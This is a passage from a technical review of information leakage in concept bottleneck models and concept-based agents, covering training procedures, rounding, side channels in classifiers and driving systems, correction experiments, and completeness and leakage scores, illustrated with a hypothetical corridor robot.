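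The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90 percent whenever λ was 0.1 or less. It reached an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the two true signs. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The three signs were independent in the data, yet each of the two concept outputs predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, so both outputs carried information about a sign they weren't labeled for.

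The same year, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, ran a similar test on the knee x-rays. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten concepts each, and compared each bottleneck's errors in grading arthritis with those of a model given the true value of that concept.

| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
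|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and about equally well whichever concept it kept. A network that graded the knee from one concept alone would do worse with an uninformative concept than with an informative one, as the model with the true values did. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three procedures that makes a bottleneck work as intended.

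Their figures largely support this, but the independently trained model had a slightly lower error than the true values on six of the ten concepts. An unrounded estimate can contain information about a symptom's severity that is useful even to a grader trained on exact labels, so independent training may reduce leakage without ending it. It also doesn't ensure that the head uses the right part of the image. Maps of which pixels affected the "wing pattern" output highlighted the whole bird under both joint and independent training, though Margeloiu and colleagues caution that such maps may not suit bottlenecks.

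Independent training lowers accuracy, especially when concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that bird classifiers trained independently lost more accuracy than other classifiers when the list of concepts was shortened, and therefore argues that some leakage is worth having.

### Action values computed from predicted futures

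Agents that predict amounts, such as future fuel use, are designed to pass on continuous values. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) built an agent that computes its action values entirely from such predictions.

The designers first choose features that people can understand. For a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a target, these include the change in its velocity and its use of the main engine. For each action, one network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes that action and then follows its own policy, with later amounts counting for less. These predictions form a list of numbers, Q_F(s, a). A second network, C, combines them into the value of the action:

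Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, so changing a prediction can change its choice, whereas changing the belief map of Yau and colleagues cannot.

An explanation compares two actions, a and b. Its starting point is the difference Δᵢ between the two predictions for each feature i. If C were a weighted sum, each feature's contribution to the preference would be its weight times Δᵢ. For other functions, Lin, Lam and Fern use integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from b's predictions to a's and averages how sensitive C is to each feature along the way. With those averages θᵢ as weights, the contributions add up to the whole preference:

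Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ θᵢ · Δᵢ

This list gets long when there are many features, so the agent can present just the smallest set of favourable contributions that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. If the contributions are +5, +2, +1 and −4, the +5 is enough.

The agents learned as well as standard agents in the landing task and in pole balancing. In Tug of War, a strategy game with thousands of possible actions, the agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. The agents' prediction errors had become small by the end of training in all three tasks.

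The explanations also exposed mistakes. In pole balancing, one agent correctly pushed its cart away from the right-hand edge of the track. In the mirror-image situation, it pushed the cart towards the left-hand edge, and the explanation showed that it gave the pole's angle too much weight relative to the danger of leaving the track. In Tug of War, an agent lost a base it had the resources to defend. According to the explanation, the agent made that choice because of the damage it expected to inflict in the other lane. Lin, Lam and Fern traced the error to training, in which the agent had never lost to that kind of attack.

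They call these explanations sound because the contributions account for the full difference in value. This shows how the predictions determine the value, but not what information the predictions themselves carry. Training lacks the incentive that produced the joint models' leaks, because the loss on action values adjusts only C and treats the predictions as fixed inputs, while the predictors learn only from the features the agent actually accumulates. The policy does affect those amounts, since different behaviour leads to different futures, but it doesn't reward the predictors for inaccuracy.

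Leaks like the one in the digit experiment remain possible. C learns from unrounded predictions, as f does in sequential training, and it could exploit any regular pattern in their errors. Even small errors could be enough, since the corridor robot needed only the difference between 0.10 and 0.11. One could test this by giving C the true future amounts, estimated by playing many games forward from the same state, and checking whether the agent still makes the same choices. Lin, Lam and Fern ran such simulations to measure the size of the errors.

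### Rounding to yes or no

The simplest way to stop the corridor robot's leak is to round the number before the policy receives it. The robot must then use the same speed in every clear corridor, so it will go too fast on wet floors or too slowly on dry ones. When a concept is missing, stopping the leak also removes whatever performance the leak had added.

Rounding can reduce accuracy even when the list of concepts is complete. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute this to relations between concepts. For example, fur and scales exclude each other, but a head that predicts each concept separately can't represent that, and may give some probability to an animal with both. A model with an unrounded bottleneck can learn to correct for this. Havasi et al. propose an autoregressive head, which predicts the concepts one after another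 and uses each prediction to make the next, so it can rule out scales once it has predicted fur.

Havasi and colleagues' hard models pass on only yes-or-no values and learn f from the true concepts. To make a prediction, the model draws 200 sets of answers from the head's probabilities and averages the resulting outputs. On the bird photographs, where the concepts are enough to determine the species, they measured the following.

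| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Unrounded, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Unrounded, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Unrounded, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Unrounded, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first column counts a photograph only if every concept is right, so the figure can be low even when there are few errors per concept. In the fourth row, which uses the λ that Koh and colleagues had chosen for this dataset, the classifier named the species correctly in 82 percent of photographs but almost never got every concept right. The hard models had a larger final network than the unrounded ones, which may explain part of their advantage in naming species.

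Havasi and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with true ones, a test that Grupen later used on agents. The independent and hard models improved as they received more true values. The sequential and joint models got worse, and they still made mistakes when every concept was correct, because the replacements erased the extra information that f relied on.

Drawing yes-or-no answers from the predictions still passes the corridor robot's policy a little information about the floor. If the head still gives 0.2 on a wet floor, one draw in five comes out as "obstacle", and the robot stops more often there than on a dry floor. But the policy can only respond as it would to a suspected obstacle, so it can't treat 0.2 as a code for going slowly.

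A hard bottleneck can still leak information through its errors. If every yes-or-no prediction equals the true value, the predictions contain nothing that the true values don't, so the leakage is zero by definition. Any leak must therefore appear as errors, which someone with labels can count. But even a low error rate can allow a large leak. One yes-or-no concept that is wrong 4 percent of the time could carry up to 0.24 bits beyond the true value, so 112 of them could carry up to 27 bits, and identifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8. The 27 bits is an upper bound, and training a head only on concept labels does not push it toward that bound.

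The autoregressive head is slow to train. Based on the times Havasi and colleagues report, it took about five times as long as an unrounded bottleneck on the birds and seven times as long on hospital records. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took 3 to 14 times as long on four image datasets. Rounding also suits yes-or-no facts better than amounts. The Lunar Lander agent could sort its predicted velocity changes into a few bands, but it would lose the fine differences that decide between two nearly equal actions.

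Kalampalikis and colleagues kept the unrounded values and limited which concepts could affect which answer. In a clothing dataset with an incomplete list of eight concepts, the true concepts allowed 60 percent accuracy, but an ordinary joint bottleneck scored 91 percent. Letting each class depend only on chosen concepts, such as "T-shirt" only on "tops", removed the surplus and lowered accuracy to about 57 percent. This method requires someone who knows which concepts should affect which classes. It also wouldn't help with the corridor robot, whose policy already has only one concept and gets the floor from its exact value.

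### Penalizing everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces all of these leaks to the concept loss. This loss rewards a value z for making the concept c predictable, which requires z to contain all the information about c but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. Even a z that encoded the entire input could satisfy the loss perfectly, as long as c could be recovered from it.

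They therefore add a penalty on the information z carries about the input X beyond the concept, I(Z; X | C). This quantity is hard to compute directly, so in training they instead penalize the squared distance between z and a fixed target for the true answer, +3 for yes and −3 for no. They also add random noise to z. The corridor robot's outputs of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to raw scores of about −2.2 and −1.4. The penalty would pull both towards −3, and the noise would help to hide any remaining difference. A weight, γ, sets the strength of the penalty relative to the task and concept losses.

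Almudévar and colleagues tested this with classifiers on five image datasets. They left some facts about the images out of the concepts and measured how much z reduced uncertainty about those facts once the concepts were known. The table gives the results for facts relevant to the task.

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, ordinary → high γ | Task accuracy, ordinary → high γ |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (generated objects) | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
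| Shapes3D (generated objects) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB (bird photographs) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animal photographs) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

On the two datasets of simple generated images, a strong penalty removed all of the extra information and most of the task accuracy. The ordinary bottlenecks had relied on information outside their concepts for that accuracy. Even a weak penalty removed information that was irrelevant to the task, which the ordinary bottlenecks had kept. Concept accuracy stayed high. On the bird photographs, the average fell only from 96.3 to 95.8 percent.

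On CIFAR-10, the same strong penalty removed almost none of the measured leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on highly varied images. A low leakage score can also mislead. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, z removed only 2.5 percent of the uncertainty about the omitted facts, the floor and wall colours. Yet the classifier identified the object's shape every time, compared with about 30 percent of the time for models restricted to yes-or-no concepts. Information that revealed the shape was still passing through the bottleneck, and measuring leakage about floor and wall colours could not detect it.

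## Channels that carry information past the predictions

If the corridor robot's only concept can't leak extra information, the robot has to use one speed in every clear corridor. Its designers could add a concept for wet floors if they think of it and can get labels. They could also add a side channel, which would let the robot slow down on wet floors even if nobody had defined a concept for them.

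### Why designers add a side channel

Concept lists are rarely complete. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured how much an incomplete list hurts the performance of image classifiers. They took two datasets whose full concept lists determine the right answer and removed most of the concepts.

| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
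|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck, yes-or-no values | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Bottleneck with 20 residual values | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On the animal dataset, the model with a residual beat the classifier that received the true concepts by more than 15 percentage points, so it was using information that the nine concepts don't contain. On the bird dataset, the true concepts would have allowed 84.9 percent accuracy, but the strict bottleneck fell far short because it often predicted the concepts wrongly. A residual may help there by conveying the same information more accurately.

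Removing such a channel also lowers performance in language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the model's final internal state is the sum of a part built from known concepts, a part built from unknown ones, and a remainder. Without the remainder, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. The developers kept the remainder. Removing it would have raised the concepts' measured contribution to 100 percent, but only because the state would have contained nothing else.

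### Forms of side channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that many published classifiers are bottlenecks with a side channel, and that they differ mainly in the form of that channel.

Some use a residual. Others compute one score from the concepts and another from the network's internal features, and add them together.

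A concept embedding replaces each concept's single number with a vector, a list of numbers. For each concept i, the network computes one vector for "yes" and one for "no" from the input, then mixes them according to the predicted probability:

eᵢ = ĉᵢ · eᵢ(yes) + (1 − ĉᵢ) · eᵢ(no)

The final part of the network reads these vectors. Overwriting ĉᵢ with 0 or 1 selects one of them, which can change the answer in a sensible way. But the network computes both vectors from the input, so the corridor robot's vector for "no obstacle" could also record whether the floor is wet. An operator who sees only ĉᵢ would not see that information.

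In a third design, the side channel selects a rule. The Concept Memory Reasoner, a classifier that Debot helped develop, learns a list of logic rules over the concepts, and a network uses the image to select which rule to apply. Anyone can see which rule the network chose, but not why. Debot and Marra describe the extreme case, in which a network supplies a rule whose answer is "yes" whatever the concepts are.

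An agent's memory can also be a side channel, depending on where it is in the network. In the tag-playing robots of Zabounidis and colleagues, the memory comes before the network splits into concepts and residual, so in the strict version anything the robot remembers has to pass through the concepts to affect an action. If the policy instead has its own memory and updates it from raw observations, as in the duck-searching agent of Roy and colleagues, the agent can act on something it saw a minute ago and never reported. A policy that remembers only earlier predictions has no side channel, though an operator who looks only at the current display could still miss the reason for an action.

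### Feature vectors in driving systems

Self-driving systems often display the cars, lanes and pedestrians they have detected. The planner may receive much more information than the display shows, so these detections may not be a bottleneck even in a system that runs perception before planning.

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, an influential example. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls it a conceptual turning point. UniAD's network tracks other road users, maps the road, forecasts everyone's movements and predicts which patches of ground will be occupied. People can view all of these results, but the planner works mainly from feature vectors, whose individual numbers have no assigned meaning.

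The planner starts with a vector that represents the car itself, which earlier parts of the network have updated using the vectors for other road users and for the road. The planner combines this vector with a command such as "turn left", then uses the result to look up the surroundings in a bird's-eye-view grid of features computed from the cameras, and produces the path. The grid is a side channel because its contents reach the planner without first being turned into detected objects or lanes. The vectors for road users can also contain information that the boxes on the display don't show.

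Some readable outputs do affect the path. The decoded positions of road users feed into the motion forecasts, so they can influence the plan indirectly. The occupancy map acts on it directly, but only after the planner has produced a path τ̂. UniAD then searches for an adjusted path τ that minimizes

λ_coord · ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ_obs · Σ D(τ_t, Ô_t)

The first term keeps the new path close to the original, and the second penalizes positions near areas that the map Ô marks as occupied. This adjustment lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39 to 1.05 percent. It also increased the distance between the planned position and the human driver's at one second from 0.44 to 0.54 metres. The occupancy map is therefore causally faithful to some extent, but it only corrects a plan that came from elsewhere.

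Hu and colleagues report that the planned path can stay reasonable even when the tracker fails to detect some objects. They present this as a strength, since later stages can recover from earlier mistakes. In such cases, the car may have responded to an object that the display did not show, or the object may not have mattered to the path. One way to find out would be to remove the object from the scene and check whether the path changes.

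Other driving systems have similar channels. According to *Divide and Merge* (2025), SparseDrive builds its planning vector from the front camera image and an estimate of the car's own previous state. *HiP-AD* (2025) stores vectors for road users, the map and the plan, and reuses them in later frames. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) includes a baseline that plans directly from bird's-eye-view features, with no perception or prediction modules.

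The components of the robotaxi company Waymo's model exchange learned vectors, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo uses the readable part, which consists of objects and road elements, to validate the driving, run simulations and evaluate the results. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both objects and sensor vectors entering the part of the model that outputs driving actions. A separate layer on the car then checks each planned path. Such a check can catch a path that would hit a listed object, however the path was produced, but a check based on the list alone would miss an object that isn't on it.

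### Robot tag with and without a residual

Zabounidis and colleagues compared the two layouts on agents in a game where attackers try to reach a goal while an equal number of defenders try to tag them or hold them off until time runs out. Only the defenders learned, while the attackers followed scripts that sent them round the left side, round the right side or in random directions.

The strict models had five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was in range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and each opponent's relative orientation and position. The models with a residual had only the first three, plus a residual of 23 values in two-against-two games. Training discouraged the residual from correlating with the concepts. The table gives the share of two-against-two games that the defenders won, before and after a program replaced every wrong concept with the correct value.

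| Defenders' model | Simulation | Simulation, corrected | Real robots | Real robots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, five kinds of concept | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Strict, three kinds | 0.23 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Three kinds and a residual | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| No concepts | 0.19 | – | 0.35 | – |

Without position and orientation, the strict model's win rate fell from 0.83 to 0.23. Adding a residual raised it to 0.51, recovering nearly half the loss. But 0.51 is the average of only two training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Zabounidis and colleagues write that some runs came close to the strict model with all its concepts, while others did much worse.

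The strict model's high score also depended on the game. The robots received the positions, velocities and orientations of all players instead of camera images, so concepts for relative position and orientation captured much of their input. Experts would find it harder to write such a complete list of concepts for a robot that sees through a camera.

On the real robots, the strict model won five of 20 games without correction and 19 of 20 when the program corrected its concepts. Its errors in position and orientation were much larger than in the simulator. With correction, the model with a residual went from two wins in 20 games to none, a drop that could easily be chance. The strict model's improvement was the only statistically significant effect of correction in any of the paper's tests.

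The residual may explain the difference, but so may the models' different concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues conjecture that the residual encoded observations distorted by the move to real robots, and an operator can't correct the residual's numbers. When the researchers corrected only range, strategy and target in the strict model, it won 20 percent of its real games, no better than without correction. The model with the residual had only those three concepts, so correcting them might have achieved nothing even without a residual. An experiment would have to give both models the same concepts to separate the two explanations.

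The predictions did influence the robots. In simulation, forcing the strategy concept to "left" or "right" moved the defenders to that side, and forcing the range concept to "yes" made them try to tag far more often.

### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra propose measuring reliance on the side channel by running the same model in two modes. In default mode, the side channel works as usual. In bottleneck mode, it has the same value r̄ for every input, so any difference between two answers must come from the concepts:

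default: f(ĉ(x), r(x))
bottleneck: f(ĉ(x), r̄)

The fixed value can be the side channel's average over the training data or a value the model learns. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with the side channel on and off, so a score of 1 means the answer never changes.

Suppose the corridor robot's side channel carries only the state of the floor, and the fixed value means dry. The robot's actions in the two modes then differ only in clear, wet corridors, which are a quarter of all cases, so the score is 0.75. If only one corridor in a hundred were clear and wet, the score would be 0.99, although the robot's speed there would depend just as much on the side channel. An agent can therefore have a high average score and still rely completely on its side channel in rare situations, which may be the ones that matter most in driving.

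The score is also only an estimate, since nobody can test every possible input. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n independent samples is likely to lie from the true value:

P(|estimate − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The paper mistakenly gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 62 percent for a measured score of 60 percent on 1,000 samples. Setting the right-hand side of the bound to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043, so the interval runs from about 55.7 to 64.3 percent. Narrowing it to two points on either side would take about 4,600 samples.

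A score of 0.5 can mean very heavy reliance, because two unrelated sources of yes-or-no answers would agree half the time if both answers were equally common. Also, an average of many residual vectors may be unlike any vector the final part received in training, so some of the disagreement may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of useful information.

### Using a side channel when the concepts are enough

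A model may rely on its side channel even when the concepts determine the answer. Debot and Marra illustrate this with two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and a task whose answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is true (exclusive or, or XOR).

Suppose the final part is linear: it multiplies each concept by a weight, adds a constant b, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. To get all four cases right, it would need

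w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, but b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy both. But the side channel can compute "c₁ and not c₂" and "c₂ and not c₁", and the linear part can then output "yes" if either is true.

A completeness score measures the information that the side channel adds to the concepts. Here the side channel adds none, so the score would show no problem, even though the answer depends on numbers that nobody can read. Designers often choose a linear final part because people can inspect its weights, but in this example that choice moves the reasoning into those unreadable numbers.

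Debot and Marra found needless reliance on the side channel in trained models too. In one task, the models had to add the digits in two images, using concepts that state which digit each image shows. These concepts determine the sum, and some of the models ended in a neural network, which can learn to add the digits. When trained only for accuracy, these models still relied heavily on the side channel. Nothing in the training favoured the readable concepts, and using the side channel could also lower the loss.

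Their remedy adds a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the answers in the two modes:

L = L_task + α · L_concept + β · D(default, bottleneck)

D measures the difference between the two modes' probabilities, and β sets how strongly training discourages reliance on the side channel. How much the model loses under the penalty depends on why it was using that channel.

On the addition task, models with a neural network as their final part reached high accuracy while barely using the side channel. Models with a linear final part could be accurate when they relied fully on the side channel but were very inaccurate without it, because the sum isn't a linear function of the concepts. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the concepts don't contain everything the task needs, so larger reductions in reliance on the side channel lowered accuracy.

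A small reduction in side-channel use can come with little loss of accuracy. Among linear models that predicted whether a face was young, the most accurate scored 84.75 percent with the penalty and 84.94 percent without it. Many of the largest weights in the unpenalized model were on unnamed side-channel values, while the largest weights in the penalized model were on concepts such as grey hair.

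Debot and Marra also tried Kalampalikis and colleagues' method of randomly switching the side channel off during training so that the model learns to use its concepts. This reduced reliance on the side channel less than the penalty did, perhaps because a model can learn to work without the channel and still use it whenever it is available. All these results come from image classifiers, with three training runs each. Applying the score to an agent would also require choosing whether to switch the side channel off for one step, which tests a single action, or to leave it off, which also changes what the agent sees next.

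### Residuals that leave room for correction

Several papers from 2026 accept the side channel and ask instead whether people can still correct the model. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it adds accuracy without making corrections useless. One condition is that the residual R holds all the information about the right answer Y that is in the input X but missing from the concepts C:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

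The other is that the useful information about each concept is in the part of the network that a correction overwrites. He encourages both by adding an intervention loss, which is the model's error after someone replaces all its predicted concepts with the true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with 22 concepts and 500 residual values. The model named 73.3 percent of species correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about as well. It also improved when it received true concepts. He then listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the final part for each species. On average, the model shared 4.3 of the five with the independent bottleneck, compared with 2.0 for a model trained without the intervention loss.

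This shows that the concepts mattered, but 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points came largely from information outside the concepts, and readers can't check what that information was. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse the model's answer with the right answer. A strict bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no values computes its answer from those values, even when the answer is wrong.

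A larger residual can make corrections ineffective. Marcou and colleagues trained models with 20 and with 500 residual values on the reduced set of bird concepts. Without the intervention loss, correcting the concepts improved the accuracy of the model with 20 but left that of the model with 500 almost unchanged. With the loss, both improved by similar amounts, so training can offset the effect. Zabounidis and colleagues had conjectured that corrections would become less effective as the residual grew. The result without the loss is better evidence for this than their own robot experiment, though it comes from classifiers.

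Marcou and colleagues also let a correction change the residual. Their model learns how concept scores and residual values vary together, and when someone changes the concept scores from μ_c to c′, it moves the expected residual from μ_r to

μ_r + Σ_rc · Σ_cc⁻¹ · (c′ − μ_c)

Here Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts, and Σ_rc contains the covariances between the residual and the concepts. With one concept of variance 1 and one residual value whose covariance with it is 0.5, raising the concept score by 2 raises the residual value by 1. If the learned covariances in Σ_rc are close to zero, the residual hardly changes.

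When the residual stays fixed, correcting a predicted concept can make the agent's action worse. Suppose the corridor robot's prediction head mistakes shadows for obstacles, and its residual carries a signal for shadows. The policy learns to drive on when "obstacle: yes" appears with the shadow signal, because the corridor is then clear. If an operator corrects the prediction to "no", the residual still signals a shadow. That combination never occurred in training, so the robot might stop.

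Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting the concepts can increase the expected error by any chosen amount, even when the second of Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes.

They then measured the effect on bird photographs, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts and correcting each set in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the error was at some point higher than with no correction. Correcting sets that left out more of the information needed for the task tended to do more harm. People who oversee a model will rarely check all 50 concepts, so they could stop at a point where their corrections have increased the error.

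Verghese and colleagues reduced this harm by adding another loss during training. They corrected a random group of concepts, then corrected one more and penalized any increase in error. This lowered the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4 percent and cut the average worst rise in task loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

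## Scores for whether the predictions are complete

Correcting an agent's concepts tends to do more harm when the list of concepts leaves out more of what the task needs. Some scores measure how much the list leaves out, and others measure how much of the missing information reaches the predictions anyway.

### Defining completeness

Let C stand for the true values of all the concepts and A for the action. The concepts are complete when someone who knows C has no uncertainty left about the action:

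H(A | C) = 0

The corridor robot's single concept falls short of this. The robot stops half the time and uses each of its two speeds a quarter of the time, so

H(A) = ½ · log₂ 2 + ¼ · log₂ 4 + ¼ · log₂ 4 = 1.5 bits

Whether there is an obstacle determines whether the robot stops, which gives 1 bit of information about its action. When the corridor is clear, the two speeds are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in half of all cases, or 0.5 bits on average. A policy that used only this information could choose the right action every time there was an obstacle and half the time otherwise, so its accuracy would be at most 75 percent. Adding a second concept for wet floors would remove the remaining uncertainty.

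Completeness can be measured against the action the agent takes, A, or the action it should take. A robot that always drives at full speed has H(A) = 0, so any list of concepts, even an empty one, is complete for its own behaviour. The same list may be far from complete for the right action. Research on classifiers mostly uses the correct label in place of A, which helps designers judge whether a model restricted to the concepts could perform the task. Explaining a particular agent requires using its own actions.

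Many policies also choose partly at random, and no concept can predict a random draw. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the whole observation X removes that part:

I(A; X | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | X, C)

None of the corridor robot's actions are random, so the result is still 0.5 bits. For an agent with a memory, X has to include everything the agent has observed so far. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls a positive value of this quantity "task leakage", with the label in place of the action. The name is confusing because the quantity measures the information missing from the true concepts, not the information in the predicted values.

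### Completeness as a ratio

Havasi and colleagues turned the definition into a score between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, the version that Debot and Marra reproduce is

τ = I(A; C) / I(A; C, X)

The score is the information the concepts provide about the action, divided by all the information available about it. For the corridor robot, it is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

Estimating τ requires a trained model with a side channel r. For the denominator, the model uses the actual side-channel values. For the numerator, a second model estimates those values from the concepts alone, and the first model predicts from the estimates. Suppose the robot's side channel carries the state of the floor. In a clear corridor, the second model's estimate is wet or dry with equal probability, so the average uncertainty about the action rises from 0 to 0.5 bits, and the score is (1.5 − 0.5) / (1.5 − 0),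 again 0.67.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on both models. If the guessing model is poor, the concepts look less complete than they are. If the side channel never learned to detect wet floors, the denominator also falls to 1 bit and the score rises to 1, even though the concept list hasn't changed.

Yeh and colleagues proposed a score in 2020 that uses accuracy instead. It subtracts the accuracy of guessing from both the best accuracy obtainable from the concepts and the accuracy of the full model, then divides the first result by the second. In the corridor, always guessing "stop" would be right half the time, so the robot scores (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The same list is therefore 67 percent complete by information and 50 percent complete by accuracy. A score of 1 means the same thing on both scales here, but scores between 0 and 1 aren't comparable.

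### Surplus accuracy

An incomplete list of concepts limits how accurate a model can be if it uses only those concepts, so any accuracy above that limit must come from something else. The corridor robot with the unrounded output is always right, 25 percentage points above its limit of 75%.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for image classifiers that use concepts, reports a much larger surplus. One of its datasets, PartImageNet, has 40 concepts for parts of objects and 158 classes, many with the same parts. A classifier trained on the true concept values reached about 12 percent accuracy.

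| Model on PartImageNet | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three models that pass on yes-or-no values | 98% | 9–10% |
| Three models that pass on continuous values or vectors | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | – | 77% |

The models with continuous values or vectors predicted the 40 concepts almost perfectly, but they still gained about 60 points from information that those concepts don't contain. Alshami and colleagues' own figures make it hard to believe, as a general rule, their suggestion that high concept accuracy probably limits leakage. The corridor robot is also evidence against it, because its display was never wrong.

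Surplus accuracy can miss leaks in models that perform badly. In Marcou and colleagues' bird experiment, the side channel raised accuracy, but accuracy stayed below the limit set by the true concepts, so the surplus was negative. That limit also depends on the classifier fitted to the true concepts. If the classifier is too simple to combine them well, the limit comes out too low and a model without a leak appears to have one.

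### Information in the predicted values

The leakage measure of Makonnen and colleagues, I(A; Ĉ | C), uses the predicted values Ĉ directly. It can't exceed I(A; X | C), because the network computes its predictions from the observation X and so can't add information about the right action A that the observation lacks. The measure must therefore be zero if the true concepts C determine the right action.

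To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. They then subtract the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper limit on the entropy it estimates, so the difference can be too high or too low.

In tests on artificial data with 30 built-in levels of leakage per configuration, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the true amount, but how reliably depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was steadier than a random forest or a small neural network. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true amount of leakage.

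Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare each predicted concept with its own true value instead. Their concept-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; A) − I(cᵢ; A)] / H(A))

The corridor robot's unrounded output carries all 1.5 bits about the action, while the true concept carries 1 bit, so the score is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. A model's overall score is the average of the scores for its concepts.

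Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the problem such a score should detect. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread elsewhere, which none of the biopsy concepts cover. During training, the model may learn to encode information about the spread in its value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

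Their second score, inter-concept leakage, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) · H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the robot also reports whether a door is open, and doors and obstacles are independent. Its obstacle output is 0.1 or 0.2 in a clear corridor and 0.8 or 0.9 in a blocked one. The higher number in each pair means the door is open. The obstacle output then has an entropy of 2 bits and shares 1 bit with the door output, so the score is 1 / √2, or about 0.71. If an operator corrects the door report, the obstacle output still contains the old information about the door.

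Researchers disagree about how harmful this is. Parisini and colleagues note that the duplicate information can help a model correct its errors when it predicts some concepts badly. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts that information from outside the list can be useful if designers control it, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

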